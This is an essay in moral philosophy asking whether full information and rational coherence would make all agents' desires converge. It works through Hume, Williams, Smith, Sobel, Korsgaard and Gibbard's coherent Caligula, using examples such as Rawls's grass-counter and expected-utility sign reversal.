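# Ideally coherent eccentrics: whether full information and consistency make everyone's desires agree

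## What an ideally coherent eccentric is

An ideally coherent eccentric is an imagined person who knows all the relevant facts, reasons without error, has no conflicting attitudes, and still wants something that strikes nearly everyone as monstrous, self-destructive or pointless. Philosophers invent such people to test theories that make a person's reasons, or what is good for her, depend on what she would want if she were fully informed and coherent. The phrase "ideally coherent eccentrics" appears in the subtitle of Sharon Street's 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, according to the Philosophie.ch bibliography, but the idea is much older.

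The best-known ancestor of the ideally coherent eccentric appears in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume claimed that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does nothing contrary to reason. He was not recommending the preference or calling it sane. His claim followed from his view that reason finds out what is true, so only something that can be true or false can conflict with it. Beliefs can conflict with reason because they represent the world as being a certain way, but passions represent nothing. Hume wrote that being angry refers to other objects no more than being thirsty or over five foot tall does.

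Hume therefore allowed only two ways for a desire to be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that will not bring about her end. Even then, he thought, the fault lies in the judgment and not in the desire. The man who would rather the world were destroyed than have his finger scratched need make neither mistake. He may know exactly what the end of the world involves and that it will spare him the scratch. Hume's two other examples get less attention. One person accepts total ruin to save a stranger from the slightest uneasiness, and another prefers what he himself admits is his lesser good. Hume thought that people often knowingly act against their own interest, as this last person does.

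This position is now called instrumentalism, which Fehige defines in *Instrumentalism* (2001) as the doctrine that a choice of means can be more or less rational but the ends cannot.

### Reasons, and where they come from

A *final desire* is a desire for something for its own sake. If someone wants money to buy a boat, wants the boat in order to sail, and wants to sail for no further purpose, their desire to sail is final. A *normative reason*, or simply a reason, is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or wanting something, whether or not it motivates anyone. Rain is a reason to take an umbrella even for someone who doesn't know it is raining.

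Subjectivism about reasons is the view that a person's reasons ultimately depend on her own desires or values, actual or idealized. More precisely, David Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, counts a theory as subjectivist to the extent that it derives an agent's reasons from the contingent concerns she would have in some procedurally specified circumstances. The concerns are contingent in that she might have had different ones, and the circumstances are procedurally specified in that their description does not mention what she ought to care about. Objectivism about reasons is the rival view that some things give a person reasons whatever she desires or values.

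A story by Henry James illustrates the contrast. Owen Wingrave comes from a line of soldiers, and his family insists that he has a reason to join the army, though he hates everything about military life. Bernard Williams observed in *Internal and external reasons* that the family would not withdraw this claim on learning that none of Owen's motives would lead him to join. Williams called reasons that depend on the agent's own motives "internal" and reasons that do not "external", and he doubted that there are any external ones. He argued that if Owen has an external reason to join, he could come to be moved by it through deliberating correctly. But deliberation has to start from a motive he already has. If it can lead from one of those motives to joining the army, the reason was internal all along, and if it cannot, Williams saw no rational way for Owen to acquire the new motive.

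Most readers will probably side with Owen, which is easy when the supposed reason is family honour. The eccentrics are harder cases because the supposed reason is weightier, such as another person's agony or the eccentric's own.

### Why subjectivists idealize

Williams used an example to show what is wrong with the crude subjectivist view that a person has a reason to do whatever serves a desire she has. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain the act and show that he is acting rationally relative to what he believes, which might lead a theorist to say that he had a reason. Williams thought it much more natural to say that the man has no reason to drink it and only thinks he has. He proposed that a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false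 belief, or if the belief that the act would satisfy it is false. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle gives him no reason because he has that desire only as a result of his mistake. His desire for gin does not depend on the mistake, but it gives him no reason to drink from this bottle because doing so would not satisfy it.

The correction can also reveal a reason that ignorance hides from a person. Sobel's rationale for the procedure is that a desire informed about its object is more fully a desire for that object as it really is, while a desire based on error is for something the person has only imagined.

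So far the theorist has corrected beliefs and left ends alone, but most subjectivists want to correct more. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, collects everyday cases in which people seem to go wrong about what they want. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco for a holiday, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she has a ticket to Los Angeles, she will pay to swap it for San Francisco, pay again for New York, and pay a third time to get back to Los Angeles. She ends where she began with less money, and on reflection she would make her preferences consistent. Denny is about to buy a grand piano, though he knows that the same sum given to a malaria charity would save several lives. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would give the money away.

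If Denny makes a mistake, it is a different kind from the petrol drinker's, because he isn't missing any facts. Carlsmith suspects that idealization gets some of its appeal from cases like the petrol, where the theorist only helps someone get what he already wants, and then has to do the much messier job of settling what a muddled person wants. The suspicion seems fair, and it bears on the eccentrics because they are not muddled and are already the kind of agent that idealization is supposed to produce.

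### The pattern of the theories, and convergence

The theories in question fit one schema: X is good for A, or A has a reason to want X, if and only if, and because, A would want X under conditions C. The words "and because" express the subjectivist claim that A's informed desire makes X valuable for A. They exclude the objectivist view that a fully informed person would notice which things are worth wanting, so that her desire is evidence of their value.

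Three versions have been especially influential. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated confrontation with the relevant information. Murphy (1999) quotes his corollary that a desire is irrational if it cannot survive clear and repeated judgments about established facts. Peter Railton held that a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" (quoted in Loeb 1995) if he saw his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of thought. In Railton's example, Lonnie is unwell and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help, and would want the actual Lonnie to want those. David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposed that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions.

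Lewis went on to ask who "we" are, and the answer matters for convergence, the claim that the idealized desires of different agents would agree, at least on central matters. In its strong form, the claim covers all possible agents, whatever desires they start from. Michael Smith has argued that the concept of a reason commits us to this form. In its weak form, it covers only human beings, who share a biology and many of the same needs. Railton accepted something close to the weak form, that people have broadly similar intrinsic interests. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts even that, arguing that listening to music is good in itself for some people and not for others. The example does little to undermine the claim, since people who differ over music can still agree about agony.

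A merely possible eccentric can refute only strong convergence. The strong claim is about every possible agent, so one consistent description of an agent whose desires differ from the rest is enough to refute it, however unlikely it is that such an agent will ever exist. Refuting the weak claim would take actual eccentrics, or good grounds for thinking that actual people would turn out that way. Lewis seems to have been troubled by merely possible valuers. He wrote that his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, "but it comes too close for comfort".

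### The counterexample as an argument

Refuting strong convergence is not yet refuting subjectivism. A subjectivist can say cheerfully that different agents have different reasons. To turn an eccentric against subjectivism itself, a critic has to add a judgment about what there is reason to want:

1. This agent meets conditions C. She has all the information, and her attitudes are coherent.
2. She wants, for its own sake, something that no one has reason to want.
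3. The theory implies that she has a reason to want it. So either the theory gives the wrong verdict, or its defenders have misdescribed C.

The reverse argument uses an agent who lacks a desire that everyone has reason to have. Sobel notes that Mark Schroeder calls this type of objection the "Too Few Reasons" objection, and that its strength depends on which reason is missing. Many subjectivists have been willing to say that a person without moral concerns has no reason to be moral, but it is much harder to say that someone has no reason to avoid agony.

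There are three ways to answer. One is to deny that the agent meets C. Perhaps she has a false belief that the story does not mention, or has failed to imagine what she is asking for, or has other desires that clash with this one. Or perhaps C should include conditions that the critic left out. But adding conditions is too easy. A theorist could exclude every eccentric who enjoys cruelty by requiring that the agent care about the suffering of others. The conditions would then no longer be procedural in Sobel's sense, and the theory would take its moral content from outside the agent, as objectivists do. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard make a more ambitious claim, that purely formal conditions lead every agent who values anything to the same moral reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, some critics reply that this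 can work only with unstated realist assumptions.

Another answer is to accept that the agent is as described and does have a reason to pursue her horrible end. Humean constructivists such as Street hold that formal conditions constrain a person's reasons but do not fix their content, so much depends on the values she starts with. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers consider the resulting verdicts a serious drawback of the view.

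The remaining answer is to reject the theory. The critic takes the verdict to be plainly false and so reads the argument as a reductio, which refutes a view by showing that it has an unacceptable consequence. The strength of this answer depends on how sure anyone can be of premise 2, and subjectivists will say that premise 2 is the point in dispute.

There is also some reason to doubt Premise 1 that doesn't depend on theory. Williams considered a man who has no interest in getting what he needs, and whose lack of interest isn't due to false belief or poor deliberation. He concluded that such a man has no internal reason to pursue what he needs. He also warned that these assumptions are strong and that we would seldom think we knew them to be true. When we tell someone who claims not to care about his health that he has a reason to take his medicine, we often assume that at some level he must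 want to be well. Readers of the more lurid cases may likewise be assuming a wish that the description rules out.

### Two ways of being irrational

Much of the disagreement about ideally coherent eccentrics depends on what "irrational" means. Structural rationality is consistency among a person's own attitudes, whatever their content. Suppose someone intends to catch the eight o'clock train and believes she must leave the house by half past seven to do so, but does not intend to leave by then. An observer can see that her attitudes conflict without knowing whether the journey is worth making. She could resolve the conflict by deciding to leave by then or by giving up the train.

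Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, so a desire can be irrational because of what is desired. Suppose a man has a bad toothache and knows that a dentist could end it this afternoon, free and painlessly. He has nothing else to do and does not mind dentists, but he stays at home because he does not care whether the pain goes on for another month. His attitudes fit together well enough, so if he is irrational, it is because he ignores a reason that the pain gives him.

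Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger can meet every requirement of structural rationality. An objectivist can grant this and still call him substantively irrational. An instrumentalist will say that there is no further sense in which he could be irrational, though he can be criticized in other ways. So when two philosophers disagree over whether an eccentric is rational, they may agree about his desires and their coherence, and disagree only about what counts as irrational.

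### The cast

The best-known eccentric, named after the Roman emperor Caligula, values torturing other people for fun above everything else. The ideally coherent anorexic would rather starve to death than gain weight, and knows what both would be like. Derek Parfit's man with future-Tuesday indifference cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that what the man feels once the Tuesday arrives changes the case. Parfit also describes a similar person who has no desire now to avoid agony that will come later. Carlsmith adds agents who want to maximize suffering and agents who want to eat bricks, and concedes that a subjectivist who idealizes will have to accept that at least some such people make no mistake by their own lights. He also describes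 Clippy, a robot programmed with the goal of maximizing paperclips, so that its knowledge and intelligence could grow enormously while the goal stayed the same.

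## How much coherence demands of final desires

The philosophers who invented these people stipulate that all of them are coherent, so whether such people are possible depends on what coherence requires. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on trimmed lawns, and who supports himself by solving hard mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls expected that anyone who met him would first look for another explanation, perhaps that he dislikes people and counts to avoid them. But if counting really is all he enjoys, and nobody can change him, Rawls accepted that counting is what is good for him. The grass-counter is a more useful example here than Caligula because he hurts no one, so we won't mistake horror at what he wants for a flaw in how his desires fit together.

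### Taking the means

The weakest requirement is to take the means to one's ends, and the would-be train passenger fails it because she does not intend to leave in time. The grass-counter meets it by doing sums for money, since he has to eat in order to go on counting. Instrumentalists hold that rationality requires nothing more of him.

How much this leaves open depends partly on what counts as an end. Fehige ties ends to feeling: something is dear to a person if picturing it fully and vividly would please her. He adds conditions for awkward cases, such as a drug that makes her enthusiastic about everything. Michael Smith, who defends strong convergence, treats a similar link as a requirement of coherence. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he holds that someone who is pleased when she imagines a thing, because of what it is like, should also be disposed to bring it about when she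 believes she can. Either version would exclude a man who claims to live for counting grass but feels nothing when he pictures it, but not Rawls's man, who is delighted by the thought, or, presumably, a torturer who loves his work.

### Transitivity and the money pump

A stricter requirement is that preferences be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Francene, who paid three times to get back the Los Angeles ticket she started with, breaks this rule. Her trades form a money pump, a series of offers that an agent's own preferences lead her to accept one by one, leaving her with something she likes less than what she had at the start. This kind of argument appeals to philosophers because the critic needs no opinion about which city is best, since Francene herself would rather have the ticket and the money than the ticket alone.

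The simple money pump fails if Francene knows all three offers in advance. She knows that once she holds the New York ticket she will pay to swap it for Los Angeles, so accepting New York means ending up with Los Angeles and paying three fees. She prefers San Francisco to that, so she stops after the first trade and goes there, having paid one fee for a ticket she likes better than the one she had. Philosophers have responded by designing pumps that also work on people who look ahead, and Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the method at length.

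Francene could also avoid the charge of intransitivity by claiming that visiting New York when she might have had Los Angeles is a different outcome from visiting New York when the alternative was San Francisco. Then she never ranks the same three things in a circle. But if people may draw distinctions like this wherever they please, no pattern of choice violates transitivity. John Broome concluded in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that transitivity has content only if it is irrational to care about some differences between outcomes. So a rule that looked purely formal depends on a modest claim about what is worth caring about.

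Nobody can use the grass-counter as a money pump. He wants money only for the food that keeps him counting, and he prefers more counting to less, so he accepts only trades that he judges will serve his counting. The same is true of anyone with a consistent ranking, whatever they rank highest. A money pump requires at least two preferences that conflict, so it can show that a person's preferences conflict but not that a final desire is a bad one to have. Critics have also used money-pump arguments against future-Tuesday indifference and the wish that one's pains be past, but there too the objection must be that the person's preferences conflict.

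### Choice under risk

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern dealt with choices whose results are uncertain. Their axioms concern preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one entry. In the form now usual there are four axioms:

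- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes one lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers any gamble that offers A with some probability, and otherwise C, to the gamble that offers B with the same probability, and otherwise C.

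Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The agent's preferences fix the utilities except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, much as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The utilities only summarize her preferences. She need not calculate anything, and the numbers do not measure how happy an outcome would make her or how good it is.

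Suppose the grass-counter has a utility of 10 for a full day of counting, 4 for a morning of it and 0 for a day without any. He must choose between two parks. In the north park he has a 60 per cent chance of a full day and a 40 per cent chance of finding the gates shut. In the south park he has a 90 per cent chance of a morning and a 10 per cent chance of a full day.

North: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

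South: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6

The man who loves counting grass goes north. If we put a minus sign in front of each of his utilities, we get a man who hates counting grass exactly as much, with −10 for a full day, −4 for a morning and 0 for none. If someone forces this second man to choose a park, he goes south, because north is worth −6 to him and south −4.6.

The second man satisfies every axiom that the first does. He can compare any two lotteries, because the first man can, and his answer is the reverse of the first man's. His ranking contains no circles, because reversing a ranking does not create any. He satisfies continuity because he is indifferent between a gamble and a guaranteed morning whenever the first man is. He also satisfies independence, since that axiom applies to every pair of lotteries, whichever one is preferred. The argument does not depend on the desire being about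 grass. If the first man had wanted other people to be happy, reversing his preferences would have produced a man who wants them to be miserable and is just as consistent in the risks he takes to make them so.

The axioms do exclude some eccentrics. Hume's man, who would rather the world were destroyed than have his finger scratched, is excluded if he would refuse even the tiniest risk of a scratch to save the world. He ranks an intact world and an unhurt finger first, a destroyed world and an unhurt finger second, and an intact world and a scratched finger third. No gamble between the first and third is exactly as good to him as the second, so he violates continuity. But he violates it because he refuses all trade-offs, and a parent who refused to expose her child to even the smallest risk of death for any sum of money would violate it too. If Hume's man instead gives the three outcomes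 utilities of 10, 9 and 0, he will accept a 5 per cent risk of the scratch to save the world, since 0.95 × 10 is more than 9. He is then perfectly coherent, but he still prefers the end of the world to a certain scratch.

### Smith's demand for unity

Smith thought coherence requires more than this. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he adopted Williams's conditions for a fully rational agent, who has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. He then broadened the last condition to include trying to make one's desires, taken together, systematically justifiable, as someone working out a moral theory adjusts her principles and judgments until they support one another.

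Smith's *Internal Reasons* (1995), as quoted in a review by Overton (1996), describes a person who has several specific desires and asks whether adding a more general one that would justify them would give her a set with more "coherence and unity". If it would, she may regard the new set as rationally preferable. Smith expected such systematic reasoning to produce large changes over time, creating some final desires and destroying others.

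Requiring people to unify their desires asks a lot of them. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, imagines someone who likes greyhounds because they are strong, poodles because they are elegant and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. If she unifies these desires into a love of dogs, that love will cover Scottish terriers, which she has never met and might have disliked. Hills doubts that reason requires this step, any more than it required Europeans who had seen only white swans to conclude that all swans are white. Hills also points out that a clash between desires differs from a contradiction between beliefs. Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, but a man with five dollars who wants to give five dollars to each of two charities has made no mistake, and losing one of the desires would not make him a better person.

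If unity is a requirement, though, the grass-counter seems to meet it as well as anyone. In *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, Sayre-McCord (1985) set out what coherence requires of a moral theory. Its principles must be consistent, each must connect with the others by a path of justification, and together they must answer every question that the theory recognizes. He argued that only a theory with, in effect, a single first principle can meet all these conditions. If a theory has several, some rule has to settle conflicts between them. If that rule justifies its ranking of the principles, it becomes the first principle, and if it doesn't, the principles are no longer connected.

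The argument applies to desires with little change. A person who cares about her children, her friends, her work and music has to settle conflicts among these concerns, and no single desire obviously explains them all. If the grass-counter's one final desire is to count as many blades as he can, that desire settles every choice he faces and justifies all his other desires, including his desire to be paid for doing sums. So if unity alone decided which desires are rational, the rest of us would have reason to become more like him.

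Defenders of unity might answer that counting desires is a crude way to measure it. Sayre-McCord noticed that anyone can turn a theory with many principles into one with a single principle by joining them with "and". A good measure would have to discount such combinations, and would perhaps give credit for how much a desire explains, as scientists value a theory that covers many phenomena. But such a measure can credit a desire only for explaining other desires the person already has, and the grass-counter has no others that need explaining. Sayre-McCord observed that a theory could satisfy all his conditions without yielding one moral judgment that anyone finds attractive, and he went on to argue that philosophers should not require their working theories to be coherent.

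### From reasons to convergence

Smith never meant unity to do the whole job. His argument in *The Moral Problem* runs roughly like this:

1. What a person has reason to do in certain circumstances is what she would want herself to do there if she were fully rational.
2. Reasons are not relative to the agent, so what is a reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances.
3. Therefore, if there are any reasons at all, all fully rational agents would have the same desires about what to do in each set of circumstances.
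4. Moral argument tends to bring people to agree, which is some evidence that fully rational agents would.

The fully rational self in premise 1 is an adviser, not a model to copy. Overton gives the example of a tense person whose better self stays calm under pressure. It would be foolish for her to act as her better self would, because she may not be capable of it. She should instead ask what her better self would want her to do, given how tense she is.

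Premise 3 may look absurd, since people plainly differ in their tastes. Smith answers this by counting a person's tastes among her circumstances. He prefers beer and a friend prefers wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine he would have a reason to visit the good wine bar, so the two of them agree about what to do in each case. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) shows that this only works for preferences that a person would be happy to see change. He borrows an example from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Gibbard calls attitudes of the second sort ideals. Sobel argues that for full convergence, rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also share the same ideals, including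 quite personal ones such as always dressing fashionably.

If the grass-counter treats counting as a taste, he is no problem for Smith, because everyone could agree that a person who enjoys nothing else should count grass. He threatens convergence only if counting is his ideal, so that he would want himself to go on counting even if he came to find it dull. Smith's theory can therefore accommodate harmless eccentrics more easily than it first appears, and the difficult cases are people who hold their strange ends as ideals.

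The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Given premise 1, a person's reasons depend on her fully rational desires, so claiming that reasons are the same for everyone is the same as claiming that those desires would agree wherever there are reasons. Premise 2 therefore assumes what an opponent who believes in eccentrics denies. Even if premise 2 is granted, the conclusion holds only if there are reasons for action. Smith acknowledged this, and Overton quotes him as accepting that there may turn out to be none at all.

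In defence of premise 2, Smith argued that without it people who disagree about reasons would be talking past each other, one about reasons-for-me and the other about reasons-for-you. Sobel replies that two people can disagree about a third person's reasons. On a Humean view they disagree about what she would want after proper deliberation, and one of them is wrong, just as one of them may be wrong about what red wine does to the body. Smith also argued that if reasons depended on the desires a person happens to start with, they would rest on something arbitrary and so lack normative authority. Sobel answers that his liking for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary but still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. He adds that if Smith were right, a failure to converge would mean that nobody had a reason even to avoid pain, which he finds hard to take seriously. The ice cream reply seems right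 to me only for tastes, since Smith can accept it there.

### Can convergence exclude the obsessive?

As evidence for premise 4, Smith pointed to disputes that once seemed hopeless but that argument helped settle. Sobel doubts that argument was responsible. Much of the moral consensus in history, he writes, came from reasoning that contained factual and logical errors, was aimed at people in no position to object, or took place among people who already shared a moral vocabulary and education. Smith needs examples in which sound argument alone brought together people who began with radically different desires, and Sobel knows of none that Smith has offered. Even such examples would involve only human beings, while the claim covers every possible agent.

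In *Internal Reasons* Smith argued more directly, in a way that also gives him an answer about the obsessive who counts blades of grass. As Hills quotes him, finding a maximally coherent and unified set of desires partly means finding one that other rational creatures would also reach, because desiring alike is part of what defines them as "rational". The grass-counter then fails, however unified he is, because nobody else arrives at his desire. But the others have equally failed to converge with him, and the definition does not settle whose desires should change. Counting how many agents share a desire does not help either, since for every possible philanthropist there is a possible agent with the opposite desires. Overton adds that a person might reasonably not care whether her desires match everyone else's.

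One way to break the tie is to accuse the holdout of arrogance. Julia Markovits, a Kantian, does something like this in *Moral Reason* (2014). She grants that if stamp collecting were all she cared about, her values might look quite systematic, but she thinks she would lack humility if she dismissed what everyone else finds valuable. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, replies that this works only against a collector who thinks his own valuing gives everybody reasons and other people's valuing gives nobody any. A more modest collector thinks each person's considered values give that person reasons. He treats himself and others alike, and his view is as systematic as Markovits's. Sobel adds that "incoherent" can mean either unsystematic or self-contradictory, and that a person whose concerns do not form a tidy system may have a fault but has not contradicted herself.

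Smith now agrees that his original argument fails. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* he accepts that people whose desires are fully general, coherent and unified can still want very different things for their own sake. He also insists that agreement among actual people would not be enough. Even if everyone alive wanted only that there be as much pleasure as possible, that would be an accident, since everyone in another possible world might want something else.

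Smith's example of the difficulty is a dispute between two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, thinly disguised versions of the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them, and ends up with a stable set of beliefs and desires that differs from the other's. To decide which of them is the ideal reasoner, we have to decide whose premises were credible. Defining credible premises as those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable would be circular, because on Smith's theory what is desirable depends on what ideal reasoners would agree to want. In 1994 he tried to disqualify some reasoners for group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he could not explain either fault without assuming which desires are the right ones. Unlike the grass-counter, Shinger and Shcanlon are not strange,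 so the difficulty does not depend on a far-fetched example.

### What kind of constraint would do it

The change of sign in the lottery example can be used to test any proposed constraint. If a constraint allows a set of preferences whenever it allows the opposite set, it cannot exclude a man who wants others to be miserable without also excluding one who wants them to be happy. This is true of means-end consistency, transitivity, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and unity. It is also true of the link between wanting something and being pleased to imagine it, as long as the feelings change along with the desires.

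A constraint that passes must therefore treat some ends differently from others. The simplest way is to name them, but then the constraint is no longer procedural. A subtler way is to choose a procedure that favours certain desires without mentioning what they are for. Sobel imagines a theory that counts only the desires a person has on Tuesdays, or while wearing a hat. This theory is procedural in a thin sense because it names no goods, but there is no reason to think it reveals what she really cares about. He thinks any condition beyond consistency is justified only if it reveals what a person really cares about.

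This leaves the Kantian strategy of finding a commitment that every agent already has. Ordinary consistency could then rule out any eccentric whose ends conflicted with that commitment. Markovits argues this way from the idea that what people value matters because people matter, and Smith now looks for the shared desires in the nature of agency. Even if the strategy succeeded, it would not rule out every eccentric, since a commitment not to interfere with other people would conflict with a torturer's ends but not with the grass-counter's.

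## The ideally coherent Caligula

A torturer is a good test of the Kantian strategy because his ends conflict with almost any concern for others that a Kantian might hope to find in every agent. Gibbard (1999) gave the standard example in *Morality as consistency in living*, while discussing Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). According to Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula" has only one policy in life, to maximize the suffering of others, and he follows it with perfect consistency.

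Other writers describe a man who tortures people for fun, and he may differ from Gibbard's Caligula. If he ultimately wants fun, torture is only a means to it, and he has a reason to take up tennis if he would enjoy it more. Gibbard's Caligula would not switch to tennis. He is not selfish, since he would put up with discomfort and take a dull post in the grain office if he could cause more misery by starving a province than by working in a dungeon. More information will not soften him either, because he already knows what his victims feel, and picturing it vividly only makes him more eager to hurt them.

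Barros says we almost never meet anyone whose values are all consistent. He suspects we resist the example partly because we expect Caligula's values to contain a hidden inconsistency, though he doubts this is the whole reason.

Gibbard (2006), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, gives the wrongness of torturing people for fun as an example of a moral truth almost too clear to be worth stating. But he agrees with the philosopher G. E. Moore that someone can be wrong about a moral question without being ignorant of any natural fact, confused about any concept or making any logical error. On Gibbard's account, to think an act morally wrong is roughly to think that it warrants resentment from others and guilt from the person who did it. He can therefore condemn Caligula without finding any contradiction in him.

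Korsgaard's view requires Caligula's point of view to be incoherent. Guardo explains in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that, for her, the truth of a judgment about reasons always depends on the agent's normative point of view, but certain moral judgments are true relative to every possible point of view. One coherent point of view that lacked them would refute her. Constructivists who cannot exclude Caligula have to say that he has a reason to torture people, which *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* calls a familiar complaint against the view. His reasons would also extend to the means. Street, for instance, holds that a person who judges that she has conclusive reason to do something has a reason to take the necessary means, even if she does not know what they are. On this view, if Caligula needs a poison he has never heard of, he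 has a reason to get it.

### Korsgaard's argument from humanity

Korsgaard begins with the point that people, unlike other animals, can notice that they want something and ask whether wanting it gives them a reason to act. Her example is a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could quietly destroy it, though she would hate herself for doing so. But she has read Hume, and she believes that people disapprove of dishonesty because it usually does harm. Destroying this will would do only good, so she decides that her disapproval gives her no reason to hand it over, and that the good she could do gives her a reason to burn it.

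Korsgaard asks why the lawyer should stop there. She is inclined to care about doing good, but she was also inclined to care about honesty, and she can question either inclination in the same way. The argument from humanity is Korsgaard's attempt to say where such questioning ends. It runs roughly like this:

1. A reflective person cannot simply act on a desire. She has to endorse it first, which means treating it as a reason.
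2. To endorse some desires and reject others she needs a principle, and her principles express her view of who she is. Korsgaard calls this view a *practical identity*: a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living, such as friend, citizen or psychiatrist.
3. She might have had different identities, but she could not have done without any, because a reflective animal needs one in order to act. This reflective nature is what Korsgaard means by our humanity.
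4. Her particular identities can give her reasons only if it matters whether reflective animals live up to the identities they have. So if she takes anything at all to be a reason, she must value her own humanity.
5. Other people have the same humanity, so she must value it in them too.

Korsgaard later restated the idea behind the fourth step in *Valuing Our Humanity*. When we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so worth pursuing for any rational being, she writes, we express "the value we necessarily place upon ourselves".

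Caligula can accept the early steps of Korsgaard's argument. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asked her why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could just watch what the unreflective self believes and does, and why its decisions must rest on reasons that apply generally. These are good questions, but Caligula does not raise them, because he has reflected on his cruelty and endorses it, and his policy is fully general.

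Korsgaard also admits that needing a principle does not determine which one to adopt. She uses "categorical imperative" for the bare requirement to act on a principle that one can will as a law, and "moral law" for the requirement to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together in a workable system. An egoist whose principle covers only her own life meets the bare requirement, and Caligula seems to meet it too.

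Korsgaard's argument has an awkward result if it stops before bringing in humanity. She holds that we have an unconditional obligation not to do what would destroy the identity that matters most to us, so if Caligula values himself above all as a maker of misery, he has an obligation not to show mercy. G. A. Cohen made a similar complaint in *Reason, Humanity, and the Moral Law* (1996), a comment published in Korsgaard's book. His example was a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and has to steel himself to do the hideous things it sometimes requires. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's obligation to his code is in a sense real, but that if he kept reflecting he would discover a deeper obligation to give up his role.

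It is doubtful that further reflection would lead him there. If someone asks Caligula why it matters that he keep to his policy, he can answer that more people will suffer if he does. He values himself only as an efficient means of causing misery, and he would give up his throne to a crueller man. Korsgaard would say that he is now treating suffering as good in itself, and she rejects the idea that things can be good apart from anyone's valuing them. But Caligula doesn't need that idea. He can say that suffering matters to him because he values it, without adding that his valuing it counts because he himself is valuable.

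Street thinks the demand for a further answer is confused. In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), she argues that a person can question any of her values by relying on others, but cannot set them all aside at once and still ask what matters, because she would have no standard left by which an answer could be right or wrong. If so, the lawyer's questioning can end in values that she happens to have and keeps on reflection, whether or not every agent shares them.

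Korsgaard limits what she claims for the fourth step. The laws arising from our shared humanity, she says, do not abolish the laws arising from less basic identities, and do not always override them. So a Caligula who came to value humanity, his own and other people's, might still face a conflict between that value and the value he puts on suffering, and she does not say how he should settle it.

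### Willing the policy for everyone

Perhaps Caligula contradicts himself in a simpler way, by acting on a policy he could not want everyone else to adopt. Kant tested principles by asking whether a person could will that everyone act on them. Korsgaard borrows an example from Plato, in which a man keeps a borrowed weapon because he wants it. If everyone did this, nobody would lend weapons, and he could not get one by borrowing. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985), Korsgaard argued that Kant had this kind of contradiction in mind, in which a principle no longer achieves its purpose once everybody adopts it.

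Caligula's principle achieves its purpose when everybody adopts it. Suppose ten people can each inflict one unit of suffering a day on each of the others. If only Caligula does so, the other nine suffer a total of 9 units a day. If all ten do so, each of those nine suffers one unit from Caligula and eight from the rest, for a total of 81. Caligula will also suffer nine units a day. But even if this leaves him too weak to hurt anyone, the other nine will still suffer a total of 72 units a day, eight times what he could inflict alone.

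Caligula does not count his own nine units because he wants others to suffer. He has no other final desires, so he minds his own pain only if it keeps him from causing suffering, and here the others make up many times over for the suffering he fails to cause. He can therefore will his policy as a law for everyone, even though it makes him a victim too.

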